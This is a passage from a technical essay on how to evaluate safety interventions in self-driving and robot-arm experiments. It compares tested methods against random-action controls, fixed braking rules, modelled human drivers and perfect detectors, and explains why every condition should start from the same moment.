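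### Rescaling the success rate

At 20 km/h, random actions avoided the collision in 24% of runs and the module in 71%, so blind disturbance gets about a third of the way to the module's success rate. The rest can be expressed on a scale where 0 is the random control and 1 is a perfect record:

rescaled score = (*M* − *R*) / (100 − *R*)

The rescaled score is (*M* − *R*) / (100 − *R*), where *M* is the method's success rate in per cent and *R* is that of the random control. For the CARLA averages, it is (71 − 24) / (100 − 24), or about 0.62, and at 30 km/h it is 0.58. On average, 76 of 100 runs fail with random actions, and the module's choice of actions reduces these failures to 29, a cut of 62%. The rescaled score is therefore 1 minus a risk ratio, with the random control in place of the no-action control.

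The rescaled score can distinguish results that look alike in percentage points. At 30 km/h, the module beat random actions by 15 points against the vending machine, 15 against the blue car and 17.5 against the orange car. The rescaled scores are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.19, which means the module eliminated half of the failures that random actions left against the vending machine, but less than a fifth against the orange car.

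The score becomes unstable when random actions already do well, because the formula divides by their failure rate, which is then small. One more collision with the vending machine in the module's 20 runs would have lowered its score from 0.50 to 0.33. The formula also assumes that a 100% success rate is attainable, which may not be true if some responses start too late for any manoeuvre to work.

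### What "random" has to specify

Maguire and colleagues drew new pedal and steering values at each of the 30 time steps. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a single draw has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29, and the average of 30 independent draws has a standard deviation of 0.29/√30, or about 0.05. The average therefore nearly always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, neither pedal is pressed and the wheels are straight, so the random control's commands, averaged over the response, amount to coasting straight ahead.

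The control could instead draw one pair of values and hold it for the whole 1.5 seconds. The average command would then equal that draw and have the full standard deviation of 0.29. One in four held draws would apply at least half of the available braking, while commands redrawn at every step average that much braking in fewer than one in a million responses.

The car's inertia smooths the redrawn commands further, because each lasts a twentieth of a second and a car weighing more than a tonne barely responds to a steering input that reverses so soon. The module, by contrast, can hold one combination of pedal and steering once its bonus for experimenting disappears after a quarter of a second. Some of its lead over random actions may therefore come from holding an action steadily, whichever action it is.

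A control with held draws would test this, and a rough calculation suggests that it would be harder to beat. To stop within 1.5 seconds, a car at 20 km/h has to slow down at 3.7 metres per second squared, a little less than half of what good brakes manage on a dry road. If braking force is proportional to the pedal value, about 27% of held draws provide at least that much. Braking alone would then save more runs than the 24% that the redrawn actions saved in total, and steering would save some more. (The redrawn actions did better than pure coasting, possibly because a car's brakes are stronger than its engine, so that an even mixture of braking and throttle still slows it down.)

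The range of the draws matters as much as the holding time. If the steering values vary only between 0.45 and 0.55, the car hardly leaves its lane, and the control differs little from no action. If the pedal values come only from the lower half of the scale, the car brakes at every step, with half force on average. By the same rough calculation, this control would stop the car within 1.5 seconds in about three runs out of four, slightly above the module's success rate. But its actions would no longer be chosen blindly, because the experimenter would have built in the knowledge that slowing down helps, which the module had to infer from its camera images.

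Joint speed limits and smoothing filters can also distort the comparison. Many robots cap commands at their joints' speed limits, so if most random draws exceed those limits, the joints mostly move at full speed in one direction or the other. If the tested method's commands pass through a smoothing filter and the random ones don't, the random control may fail because its movements are jerky. The comparison isolates the choice of action only if both sets of commands go through the same limits and filters.

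A random-action control can also do worse than no action, as it probably does in power grids, and then it is easy to beat. Even trained recovery controllers can do worse than no action. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested several on a simulated two-legged walker, all with the same trigger. The best one, which had prevented 97% of impending falls in a separate test, cut the number of falls during training to about a quarter of the number with no recovery controller. Two weaker ones, which had prevented 72% and 58%, led to about three times as many falls as having no recovery controller.

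### Random moments instead of random actions

In some interventions the response is always the same, and the method only determines when it happens. Experimenters then have to randomise the timing, using a matched random control that intervenes as often as the tested method but at randomly chosen points.

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used such a control to test a monitor for robot arms. The robot's policy proposes movements in chunks of 16 commands, about a second of motion. Before the robot carries out a chunk, the policy's own video model generates a rough prediction of how the scene would look afterwards. A small neural network called Safe-Guard then estimates the risk of a hazard, such as a collision or a dropped object, from this prediction, the camera views, the arm's position and the 16 commands. If the risk score reaches 0.40, the robot rejects the chunk and retreats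 towards the point where its last accepted chunk began. The policy then observes the scene again and proposes another chunk. After three rejections in a row, the robot stops.

A retreating arm is less likely to knock something over, so a monitor that rejects more chunks will prevent more hazards, even if it rejects the wrong ones. When Shan and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.60 to 0.30, the share of rejected chunks rose from 3.1% to 9.8% and the share of hazardous trials fell from 12.5% to 5.6%. The robot also spent three times as long retreating. To separate the effect of choosing the right chunks from the effect of rejecting often, they used a random control that rejected each chunk with a probability of 5.4%, the share that Safe-Guard rejected at its normal threshold.

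They ran the comparison in a simulator on four tasks: ordering blocks by size, passing an object from one arm to the other, hanging up a mug and stacking two blocks. Each task had 20 trials in clean scenes and 20 in randomised scenes, where the simulator varies things like lighting and clutter. All conditions started from the same seeds.

| Condition | Hazardous trials, clean | Hazardous trials, randomised | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed, randomised |
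|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 21.3% | 27.5% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| Random rejection | 18.8% | 25.0% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Safe-Guard without imagined futures | 12.5% | 16.3% | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Safe-Guard | 6.3% | 10.0% | 88.8% | 82.5% |
| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 3.8% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

Each percentage comes from 80 trials. Across both kinds of scene, 39 of 160 trials were hazardous with the policy alone, 35 with random rejection and 13 with Safe-Guard. The small effect of random rejection is about what one would expect, since rejecting 5.4% of all chunks at random also rejects about 5.4% of the dangerous ones. Safe-Guard's rescaled score relative to random rejection is 0.63.

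The perfect detector rejects exactly the chunks that cause a hazard when the simulator replays them from the saved state. Five of its trials were still hazardous, because some hazards begin after an accepted chunk has ended, for example when an object tips over after the robot has put it down.

Most of Safe-Guard's rejections were false alarms. Shan and colleagues replayed all 208 rejected chunks and found that only 47 of them, or 23%, would have caused a hazard. The other 161 each caused an unnecessary retreat, which lasted 1.4 seconds on average. The 23% hit rate is still well above chance. In a larger run, 178 of 9,936 proposed chunks were hazardous, so a random rejection would be right less than 2% of the time.

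The larger run had 400 randomised trials, 100 per task, again with the same seeds in every condition. The policy alone had 108 hazardous trials (27.0%), a version of Safe-Guard trained from scratch had 43 (10.8%), and a competing monitor that rejected about as many chunks had 61 (15.3%). This run had no random control, so the direct evidence that Safe-Guard beats random rejection comes from the 160 trials in the smaller run. But a random control would hardly have changed the conclusion, because Safe-Guard rejected 7.2% of the chunks, and rejecting that share at random would probably have left about 100 of the 108 hazardous trials.

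The random control rejected 5.4% of chunks in every task, which matched Safe-Guard's overall rejection rate but not how its rejections were distributed. Safe-Guard rejected more chunks when the task was hanging up the mug, which was the most hazardous task. A monitor that had only learned to reject more chunks in that task would also have beaten the random control. But this difference between tasks can't fully explain the result, because Safe-Guard removed at least half of the hazards in each of the other tasks too. A stricter control could reject chunks at the times Safe-Guard rejected them in another trial of the same task, which would match both the rejection rate for each task and the way rejections cluster.

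In *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026), the controller calls a search procedure when the risk is high, at regular intervals or at random moments, depending on the condition. Every condition has the same cap on the number of calls. The regular schedule is a useful addition because random calls can bunch together and leave long gaps.

Even a monitor that clearly beats matched random interventions may not be worth using. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examined monitors that stop a robot arm when they predict failure, so that it can start the task again. Standard measures of detection quality and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. But when the team measured the resources needed to eventually complete the task, no monitor did better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. Failures in the simulator only ran until a time limit, so stopping them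 early saved little, whereas a false alarm threw away an attempt that would have succeeded. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would do worse than never intervening if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. False alarms did much less harm in the WAtcher trials, because the robot retreated briefly and then carried on.

### Removing or replacing the guiding signal

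Safe-Guard's lead over random rejection shows that it selects dangerous chunks better than chance, but not that the imagined futures are the reason. The network also receives the camera views, the arm's position and the commands, and it could have learned from these alone that certain movements near a table are risky. To find out whether a signal guides an intervention, experimenters have to remove it or replace it with something uninformative, and leave everything else unchanged.

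Shan and colleagues trained a version of Safe-Guard without imagined futures and set it to reject the same share of chunks. It had 23 hazardous trials out of 160, compared with 35 for random rejection and 13 for the full system. Slightly more than half of Safe-Guard's advantage over random rejection therefore remains without imagined futures.

Removing the pictures also gives the network less information overall, so Shan and colleagues also tried replacing them with a general forecast of the scene. The policy's video model produces this forecast while the policy is working out a movement, and it doesn't depend on the finished chunk. In the 400-trial run, Safe-Guard had 67 hazardous trials without any forecast, 59 with the general forecast and 43 with a picture of what the proposed chunk would do. Most of the improvement therefore came from linking the forecast to the particular movement.

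The kinds of hazard prevented fit this explanation. With the original version of Safe-Guard on the same 400 seeds, adding the imagined outcome reduced the trials in which an object slipped, fell or lost its support from 43 to 25, but reduced those with an unwanted contact only from 22 to 14. A collision can often be predicted from the commands for a movement, but a failed grip rarely can.

A signal's apparent importance depends on how experimenters remove it. On a benchmark of 300 proposed chunks, the original Safe-Guard had a balanced accuracy of 95.7%, which is the average of the share of hazards it detected and the share of safe chunks it accepted. Its accuracy dropped by 10.9 points when Shan and colleagues gave the trained network an imagined future from a different situation, but by only 3.7 points when they retrained it without imagined futures. A false signal misleads a network that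 has learned to rely on the real one, while a retrained network can make better use of its other inputs. The swap shows that the trained network uses the imagined futures, and the retraining shows how much accuracy a designer would lose by leaving them out.

Improving the signal raised the accuracy to 96.8% with pictures from a larger and slower video model, and to 97.9% with the true outcome from the simulator. If the imagined futures had only helped by making the network larger, how closely they matched the true outcome should not have mattered.

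The CARLA experiment has no comparable test. Its guiding signal is the rate at which the reconstruction error changes. An experimenter could leave the Bayesian optimisation unchanged but give it error rates recorded in another run, or the correct rates in shuffled order. The rest of the module's behaviour, such as how long it holds an action and how quickly it abandons old ones, would stay the same, since the penalty on older results applies whatever the camera shows. If the success rate stayed near 71%, this behaviour would explain the result rather than familiarity. If it fell to about 24%, the signal would account for nearly all of the module's advantage over random actions.

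### When random outputs score well

Random outputs can also expose a faulty measure of success. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed this for programs that watch sensor readings from water plants, servers or spacecraft and raise an alarm when something seems wrong. Such programs could trigger safety interventions. Researchers usually rate them by the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of anomalous moments detected).

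Most researchers in the field first applied a correction called point adjustment. If a detector raises the alarm at any moment during an anomaly, the correction counts every moment of that anomaly as detected, on the assumption that one alarm is enough for an operator to act. Kim and colleagues gave each moment a random score between 0 and 1 and compared the result with seven trained detectors.

| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best trained detector, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best trained detector, unadjusted |
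|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.81 |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.57 |
| Mars mission (MSL) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| Soil moisture satellite (SMAP) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| Servers (SMD) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. Without it, they were far behind on three and somewhat behind on the other two.

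Long anomalies cause the problem. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever the random score exceeds a threshold *δ*. The chance of at least one alarm during an anomaly that lasts *L* moments is

1 − *δ*ᴸ

With *δ* = 0.995 and *L* = 1,000, this chance is over 99%, although the alarm sounds at only 0.5% of normal moments. If 5% of all moments are anomalous, the adjusted F1 score is about 0.95. Random scores did worse on the server data partly because anomalies there last only 90 moments on average, which gives a random alarm fewer chances to hit one.

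Kim and colleagues proposed crediting a detector with a whole anomaly only if it flags at least a certain percentage of it. They also recommended comparing detectors with an untrained neural network with random weights, which is a stronger baseline than random scores. The network's output is close to zero whatever the input, so its reconstruction error is large wherever the sensor readings are large. This helps it detect anomalies because many of them are sudden spikes. Without point adjustment, the untrained network scored 0.789 on the water treatment data, higher than all but two of the trained detectors, so a method can do far better than chance without having learned anything useful. Only one of the seven detectors consistently beat such baselines.

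Resistance to random scores has since become a criterion for choosing metrics, and *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses it to classify them. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the replacements for point adjustment on 250 data series and found that their resistance to random scores depends on the number of random attempts. A single random attempt reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the series under every replacement metric. Under one popular metric, affiliation-F1, the best of three attempts reached that level on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. Under most metrics that combine precision and recall more strictly, even the best of 41 attempts did so on less than 15% of the series.

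The same effect can distort tests of safety interventions. If random actions have a true success rate of 24%, the best of ten series of 20 runs will more often than not show a rate of at least 40%. A team that trains ten versions of a monitor and reports the best should compare it with the best of ten random controls, or test the chosen version again on new runs.

A high success rate for random actions can mean that the situation is easy or that the definition of success is too generous. The vending machine at 30 km/h, which random actions avoided in 70% of runs, may have been an easy obstacle. A generous definition would count every run in which the car hasn't touched the obstacle by the end of the 1.5-second response. At 20 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down reaches the obstacle just before the response ends, so very light braking would count as a success even if the car hit the obstacle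 a moment later. Random actions would then succeed in many more runs than the 24% that Maguire and colleagues recorded at this speed, which suggests that their definition was stricter.

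## Simple rules, human drivers and perfect detectors as comparisons

An intervention has to beat no action and random actions to be of any use, but one that does can still prevent fewer collisions than simply braking hard. Comparing a complicated method with a fixed rule, such as full braking, shows whether it achieves more than the obvious response. A comparison with a competent human driver shows whether the method is at least as safe as the people it would replace, and a comparison with an ideal system, which has information that no real system could have, shows how much of the harm was preventable.

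### Full braking in the CARLA experiment

The module that Maguire and colleagues tested could brake fully at any step, but no condition in their experiment consisted of braking alone. Basic physics gives an idea of how such a condition might have turned out. A car that travels at speed *v* and slows down at a constant rate *a* stops within the distance

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

If *a* is 7 metres per second squared, slightly less than good brakes achieve on a dry road, the car needs about 2.2 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 5.0 metres from 30 km/h. It stops after 0.8 and 1.2 seconds respectively, within the 1.5 seconds of the response. In the 20 km/h series, the detector raised the alarm about eight metres from the obstacle on average, so a car that braked fully from the first step would typically have stopped with almost six metres to spare.

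The module failed in 29% of those runs. Full braking would have failed as often only if the alarm had come within 2.2 metres of the obstacle in 29% of the runs. The alarm distance in the other runs would then have averaged more than ten metres, given the overall average of eight. That is possible but seems unlikely, so constant full braking might well have matched or beaten the module.

This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It leaves out the tyres and brakes of the simulated car, how the experimenters measured the distance, and the time that brakes take to build up force, which adds more than half a metre for each tenth of a second at 20 km/h. If the eight metres lie between the centres of two cars, each 4.5 metres long, the gap between their bumpers is only 3.5 metres. That would still be enough at 20 km/h if the brakes acted almost immediately. For the 30 km/h series, the calculation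 shows that the car needs five metres but not whether it had them, because Maguire and colleagues do not report how far from the obstacle they started the response.

They reply, as already mentioned, that they did not set out to build the best obstacle avoider. That is a fair defence of the scientific claim, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to install in a car. The module can respond without knowing what the danger is, which would be useful in emergencies where braking is the wrong response, but all nine CARLA obstacles were stationary.

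### A braking rule against learned planners

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, tested a braking rule both where braking works and where it doesn't. Their simulator starts from recordings of real drives and generates realistic camera images for whatever path the car takes. In every scenario, another vehicle is placed so that the two will collide in about four seconds if the car keeps its speed and steering. The other vehicle stands in the car's lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times, with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

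The tests covered two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, which are neural networks that turn camera images into a planned path. Both were among the best of their time. Under the much simpler fixed rule, the car keeps a constant speed until an object appears in a corridor ahead, and then it brakes. The corridor extends two metres to either side and as far forward as the car travels in two seconds, about 17 metres at 30 km/h. The rule used the objects that UniAD or VAD had detected, so it had no better information about the road than the planners.

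In a plain count of collisions, a bump at walking pace weighs as much as a crash at full speed. Ljungbergh and colleagues therefore also gave each run a severity score:

score = 5 if there is no collision, otherwise 4 · max(0, 1 − *v*ᵢ/*v*ᵣ)

Here *v*ᵢ is the two vehicles' relative speed at impact, and *v*ᵣ is what that speed would have been if the car had done nothing. A car that hits at 10 km/h instead of 40 km/h scores 3. The no-action control scores zero by definition.

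| Driver | Average score | Collisions, all | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 69.9% | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 2.67 | 68.7% | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD, uncorrected | 0.73 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, uncorrected | 0.66 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 1.84 | 68.7% | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
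| VAD, corrected | 2.75 | 50.7% | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |

"Corrected" means that a separate optimisation step moves the planned path away from where the network predicts other vehicles will be. UniAD normally includes this step, and Ljungbergh and colleagues added it to VAD.

Without the correction, both planners drove into the stationary vehicle in roughly nine runs out of ten. The rule used the same detections and avoided the vehicle in more than nine runs out of ten. Perception was therefore not the planners' main problem, which a comparison with random steering could not have shown.

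The rule failed every time against an oncoming vehicle, because a car that has stopped in its lane still gets hit. Its head-on score of about 1.8 came entirely from reducing impact speeds by about 45% compared with no action. Lower impact speeds also explain why the rule's average score was well above the corrected UniAD's, although their collision rates were nearly the same. Only the corrected VAD beat the rule on average, but it hit stationary vehicles far more often.

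### Newer planners on the same test

Later planners collide less often, but some still score below the braking rule. In *VaViM and VaVAM*, Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) built a planner on a network that generates driving videos. It crashed in 57.9% of runs, about 11 percentage points less than the rule, but scored only 2.46. Together, the collision rates and scores imply that when a crash did happen, the planner had reduced the impact speed by about 15% on average and the rule by about 40%. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports similar results for a planner based on a language model, with a collision rate of 59.4% and a score of 2.25. Whether such planners are safer than the rule depends on how much weight is given to making crashes milder compared with avoiding them.

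Bartoccioni and colleagues also discovered a flaw in the score by accident. One of their models was so noisy that the car left the road, so it never met the vehicles that were supposed to endanger it and scored above 4.0. In response, they also measured how far a car strays from its intended path and how much closer it gets to its destination. In the head-on scenarios, their smallest model, trained on the least data, collided less often than their largest (44.4% against 56.8%) but strayed about 70% farther from the path.

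The 2026 results are much better but harder to compare. *PrismAD* (2026) divides the planning among three specialised networks. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns ordinary recorded drives into near-collisions and trains planners on suitable ways to avoid a crash. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) searches for 50 dangerous scenes that target one planner's weaknesses and trains that planner on them.

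| Source | Planner | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PrismAD* | SparseDrive | 93.9% | 82.0% |
| *PrismAD* | DiffusionDrive | 51.9% | 44.1% |
| Theocharous and colleagues | UniAD | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| Theocharous and colleagues | SparseDrive | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| Seyam and colleagues | SparseDrive | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| Seyam and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 19.2% |

SparseDrive has three different "before" figures, ranging from 28.0% to 93.9%, although all three are for the original planner on nominally the same test. The set-ups must have differed in some way that affects the results, so the 12.2% from one paper should not be compared with the braking rule's 69% from another. None of the three papers includes the braking rule in its NeuroNCAP results. Rerunning it would take little effort, and if it again crashed in about 69% of runs, that would be some evidence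 that the set-ups match.

The best of these planners probably beat the rule overall, since braking alone cannot prevent a head-on collision. It is less clear whether they beat it against stationary vehicles. Theocharous and colleagues' improved SparseDrive still hit stationary vehicles in 19.7% of runs, compared with 6% to 10% for the rule in 2024, but the version that Seyam and colleagues trained reached the full score of 5.0 against them.

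Seyam and colleagues also used a fixed rule in training. On one set of scenes, they trained DiffusionDrive either to follow a carefully computed escape route or to brake as hard as possible. The computed escapes reduced its collision rate from 37.5% to 30.8%, and braking reduced it to 33.1%. Braking therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement without computing an escape route. They explain that stopping is usually enough when there is one dangerous vehicle and no cross traffic.

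### What rules can do, and what they cost

A fixed rule can be far more capable than "brake if something is ahead". Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, replaced UniAD's learned planner with sixteen planners from robotics textbooks, which use hand-written criteria to search for a path and a speed profile. These planners received the same detections from UniAD and drove in HUGSIM, another simulator with realistic images. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, comfort and the share of the route completed.

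Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's planner, and the best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. Picking the best of sixteen inflates the result, but the gain was about seven times its standard error, and Look had not tuned any of the planners on this simulator. When a stationary car blocked the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenarios and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. When another car steered directly at the vehicle, the textbook planner was no better than UniAD's, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn.

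All sixteen textbook planners had fewer collisions per step driven than UniAD's planner, but only the two best also completed more of the route. The others drove more slowly and got less far. A fixed rule can do well on collisions simply because the car hardly moves, so experimenters also have to report how much of the route the car completes.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) adds a braking rule to a learned driving policy. The rule takes the distance to the obstacle and subtracts a safety gap of 2.5 metres and the distance travelled during a 0.4-second delay. It then uses the braking-distance formula to calculate the deceleration needed to stop within the remaining distance. The car brakes if this is more than 3 metres per second squared. In a typical CARLA run, with a stationary obstacle eight metres away and a speed of 20 km/h, the required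 deceleration is 4.7 metres per second squared, so the rule would have made the car brake.

In 150 simulated scenes, which Hiratsuka and colleagues ran twice, the rule reduced the average number of scenes with a collision where the car was at fault from 34 to 11, a risk ratio of 0.32. Scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25 in the first set of runs and from 15 to 23 in the second. The simulator doesn't count these as the car's fault, but the people inside would still get hurt. If both kinds of collision are counted and no scene had both, the risk ratio is about 0.71. In three scenes that had gone perfectly without the rule, braking led to a new at-fault collision. Hiratsuka and colleagues had adjusted the rule's thresholds on these 150 scenes, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

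The calculation for the CARLA car covers only the obstacle in front. If traffic had been following, full braking might have caused some rear-end collisions, and a gentler swerve might have been better.

### An attentive human driver

A rule shows what simple engineering can achieve, but regulators and passengers usually want to know how a system compares with a person. The result depends heavily on which person is chosen. Waymo had earlier reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and simulated its own car in place of a driver involved. The real drivers are a weak comparison because the sample includes only crashes that nobody prevented. Some of the drivers may also have been drunk, tired or distracted.

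In 2022 Waymo therefore introduced a stronger baseline, described in *Benchmarking AV Safety*. It models a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict (NIEON). According to Waymo, no real person is this consistently attentive. The first part of the model determines when the driver reacts. Reaction time is measured from the moment events violate the driver's expectations, and it is shorter when the car in front suddenly brakes hard than when a danger develops gradually. The second part determines how the driver brakes or swerves.

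The comparison covered simulated crashes in which Waymo's car had already entered the conflict and had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. The modelled attentive driver prevented 62.5% of these crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. Its collision risk was therefore 0.67 times the modelled driver's, and its serious injury risk was 0.44 times. The sample may have been small, since the collision percentages are consistent with preventing 10 and 12 crashes out of 16.

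The comparison tests only emergency responses, so it also leaves out crashes that Waymo's car avoided without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early to let another car turn. These were more than half of the potentially avoidable crashes.

A few tenths of a second in the modelled reaction time can decide the result. Suppose a driver at 20 km/h first notices an obstacle eight metres away. With a reaction time of one second, the car rolls 5.6 metres, brakes for another 2.2 and just stops in time. With 1.2 seconds, it hits the obstacle. Waymo makes its tests stricter or more lenient by changing the base reaction time, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) likens to choosing a faster or slower section of the population. Waymo sets a longer base time for conflicts with other vehicles than for those with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians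 and cyclists, so its system has to match a quicker driver when a pedestrian is in danger.

A human reference model also needs good evidence that people behave like it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) tested a newer model against human data in three kinds of conflict: a slowing car ahead, an oncoming car drifting into the lane, and a car turning into the driver's path at a junction. The researchers fitted the model's settings by hand to the first two and left them unchanged for the third, so the third tests whether the model works beyond the cases used to fit it.

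### How much was preventable

Even an ideal driver cannot avoid every collision, because some alarms come too late. An experimenter could find the ceiling in the CARLA experiment by saving the state of the simulator at each alarm and searching for any sequence of pedal and steering values that avoids the obstacle. If such a sequence existed in only 85% of runs, 85% would replace 100% in the formula, and the rescaled score for the module's 71% would rise from 0.62 to 0.77.

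Seyam and colleagues ran such a check before using their generated scenes for training. They fixed the other vehicle's movement and used a solver to search for a path that would keep the car at least four metres from that vehicle after a one-second reaction delay. The solver found no such path in 15% of the scenes, which they discarded.

Replacing one component of a system with an ideal version can also show which part causes the failures. The perfect detector for robot arms replaced only the trigger and left the retreat unchanged, so the detector did not cause the hazards that remained. In Look's experiment, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same detections, which points to UniAD's planning. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car. Look did not repeat the runs with the true positions of all vehicles, so it is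 unclear whether the detections or the planners caused these collisions.

### When the tested method and the random control tie

Suppose an intervention and random actions each succeed in 30 of 100 runs. The intervention may be useless, or there may be nothing that could have done better in that test. Clinical researchers have the same problem when a new drug does no better than a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on control groups uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial can lack it if many patients recover without treatment, if patients don't take their pills or if the measurements are too crude. One remedy is to add a third group that receives a drug already known to work. If that drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug probably doesn't work. If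 neither beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new drug.

Full braking can play the part of the established drug. The following figures are invented.

| Successful runs out of 100 | Obstacle 8 m away at the alarm | Obstacle 1.5 m away at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 30 | 30 |
| Tested method | 30 | 30 |
| Full braking | 95 | 31 |

With the obstacle eight metres away, a good response was available and the experiment could detect it, so the tie counts against the method. At 1.5 metres, full braking does no better than chance, so the tie is uninformative. The 30 successes might be runs in which the obstacle only slightly overlapped the car's path. The experimenter should start the response earlier and repeat the test before giving up on the method. If all three conditions scored above 95%, the tie would mean that the situation was too easy.

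The stationary scenarios in NeuroNCAP are a real example of the first column. The rule avoided more than 90% of the collisions, so an impossible test cannot explain the very poor results of the uncorrected planners.

The known-good condition has to work in the scenario being tested. In the head-on scenarios, the braking rule crashed in every run, but the corrected VAD avoided about a quarter of the collisions, so the rule's failure doesn't show that a collision was unavoidable. A computed escape would be a better reference there. When full braking beats random actions by 65 percentage points, the result shows only that the experiment can detect a difference of about that size, and it could still miss an improvement of five points.

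## Starting every condition at the same moment

At 30 km/h a car covers 0.83 metres in a tenth of a second, so a small head start can make up for worse actions. Suppose one method brakes at 5 metres per second squared and starts 7.2 metres from the obstacle. The car stops after 6.9 metres, just short of the obstacle. Another method brakes harder, at 7 metres per second squared, but its alarm comes 0.3 seconds later, when only 4.7 metres are left. The car now needs 5.0 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, so a count of collisions would make the weaker braking look better.

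Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) faced a similar timing problem in CARLA in *RoG-DAgger*. They improve a driving model by letting a stronger program, the expert, take over when the model gets into trouble, then training the model on what the expert does. If the expert takes over too late, it may have too little room to prevent the collision. If it takes over too early, the model gets into fewer of the dangerous situations it is supposed to learn from.

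### How a fixed trigger works

To compare responses without this distortion, experimenters ignore the detectors and set the starting moment themselves:

1. They choose the state in which the response will begin, for example with the car eight metres from the vending machine, travelling at 30 km/h with its wheels straight.
2. They let the policy drive the car into that state and then cut off its commands.
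3. They hand control to the tested response and record what happens.
4. They bring the car back to the same state and hand over to random actions, full braking or whatever else they want to compare. In the no-action control, the policy carries on.
5. They judge every run by the same definition of harm and over the same period after the handover.

The car's position, speed, heading and steering angle have to match at the start of every condition, as do the positions and movements of everyone else on the road. The response may also depend on earlier inputs. The module that Maguire and colleagues tested smooths its camera errors over several frames, so it also needs the frames from before the handover.

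In their series at 30 km/h, Maguire and colleagues started both responses at the same location relative to the obstacle. They give the speed as an average, so the car may have arrived slightly faster in some runs than in others. This variation adds noise to the results but doesn't favour either response.

If everything is equal at the handover, a difference in success rates can only come from the actions taken afterwards or from chance. But the test no longer covers the detector. An emergency that the detector would have missed counts like any other, an alarm that would have come too late now comes on time, and false alarms are left out. If the simulator waits for each decision, the test also leaves out the delay caused by computing it.

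*PREFAIL* (2026), a study of robots that lift and place objects, measures lateness directly. For each failing attempt, it defines the last moment at which stopping still helps. It counts any later alarm as an error, even if the alarm correctly identifies the failure. Timely alarms receive a second score, the time of the alarm divided by the time of that last useful moment. The ideal score is 1, because the robot then works as long as possible before being interrupted.

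### How much of the benefit a detector loses

In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one response with both kinds of trigger. They disturbed a simulated robot arm once in each attempt, for example by shifting the object it was about to grasp. Their recovery method resembles the 2021 idea of returning to familiar situations. Before the arm moves, its policy generates a series of images showing how the task should unfold. After the disturbance, the method picks one of these images and makes the policy work towards it.

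The table shows the share of disturbed attempts in which the robot still completed its task. Each of the four task groups had 120 attempts per condition.

| Start of the recovery | All tasks | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 56.3% | 52.5% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 55.8% |
| When the method's own detector raises the alarm | 64.4% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
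| At the moment of the disturbance | 74.0% | 69.2% | 65.8% | 73.3% | 87.5% |

The recovery method adds 17.7 percentage points when it starts at the right moment and 8.1 when it relies on its own detector. Imperfect timing therefore removes more than half of the benefit. The loss is less than one point in the Goal tasks and 24 points in the Long tasks, which have several steps.

The paper's abstract reports the fixed-trigger result, 74.0%. That is the right figure for judging the recovery method, but someone who installs the whole system should expect something closer to 64.4%. Shin and colleagues also tested the version with the detector on undisturbed tasks, where false alarms could do damage. It completed 92.0% of them, compared with 91.3% for the policy alone, so false alarms did no noticeable harm overall.

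### Crossing two triggers with two responses

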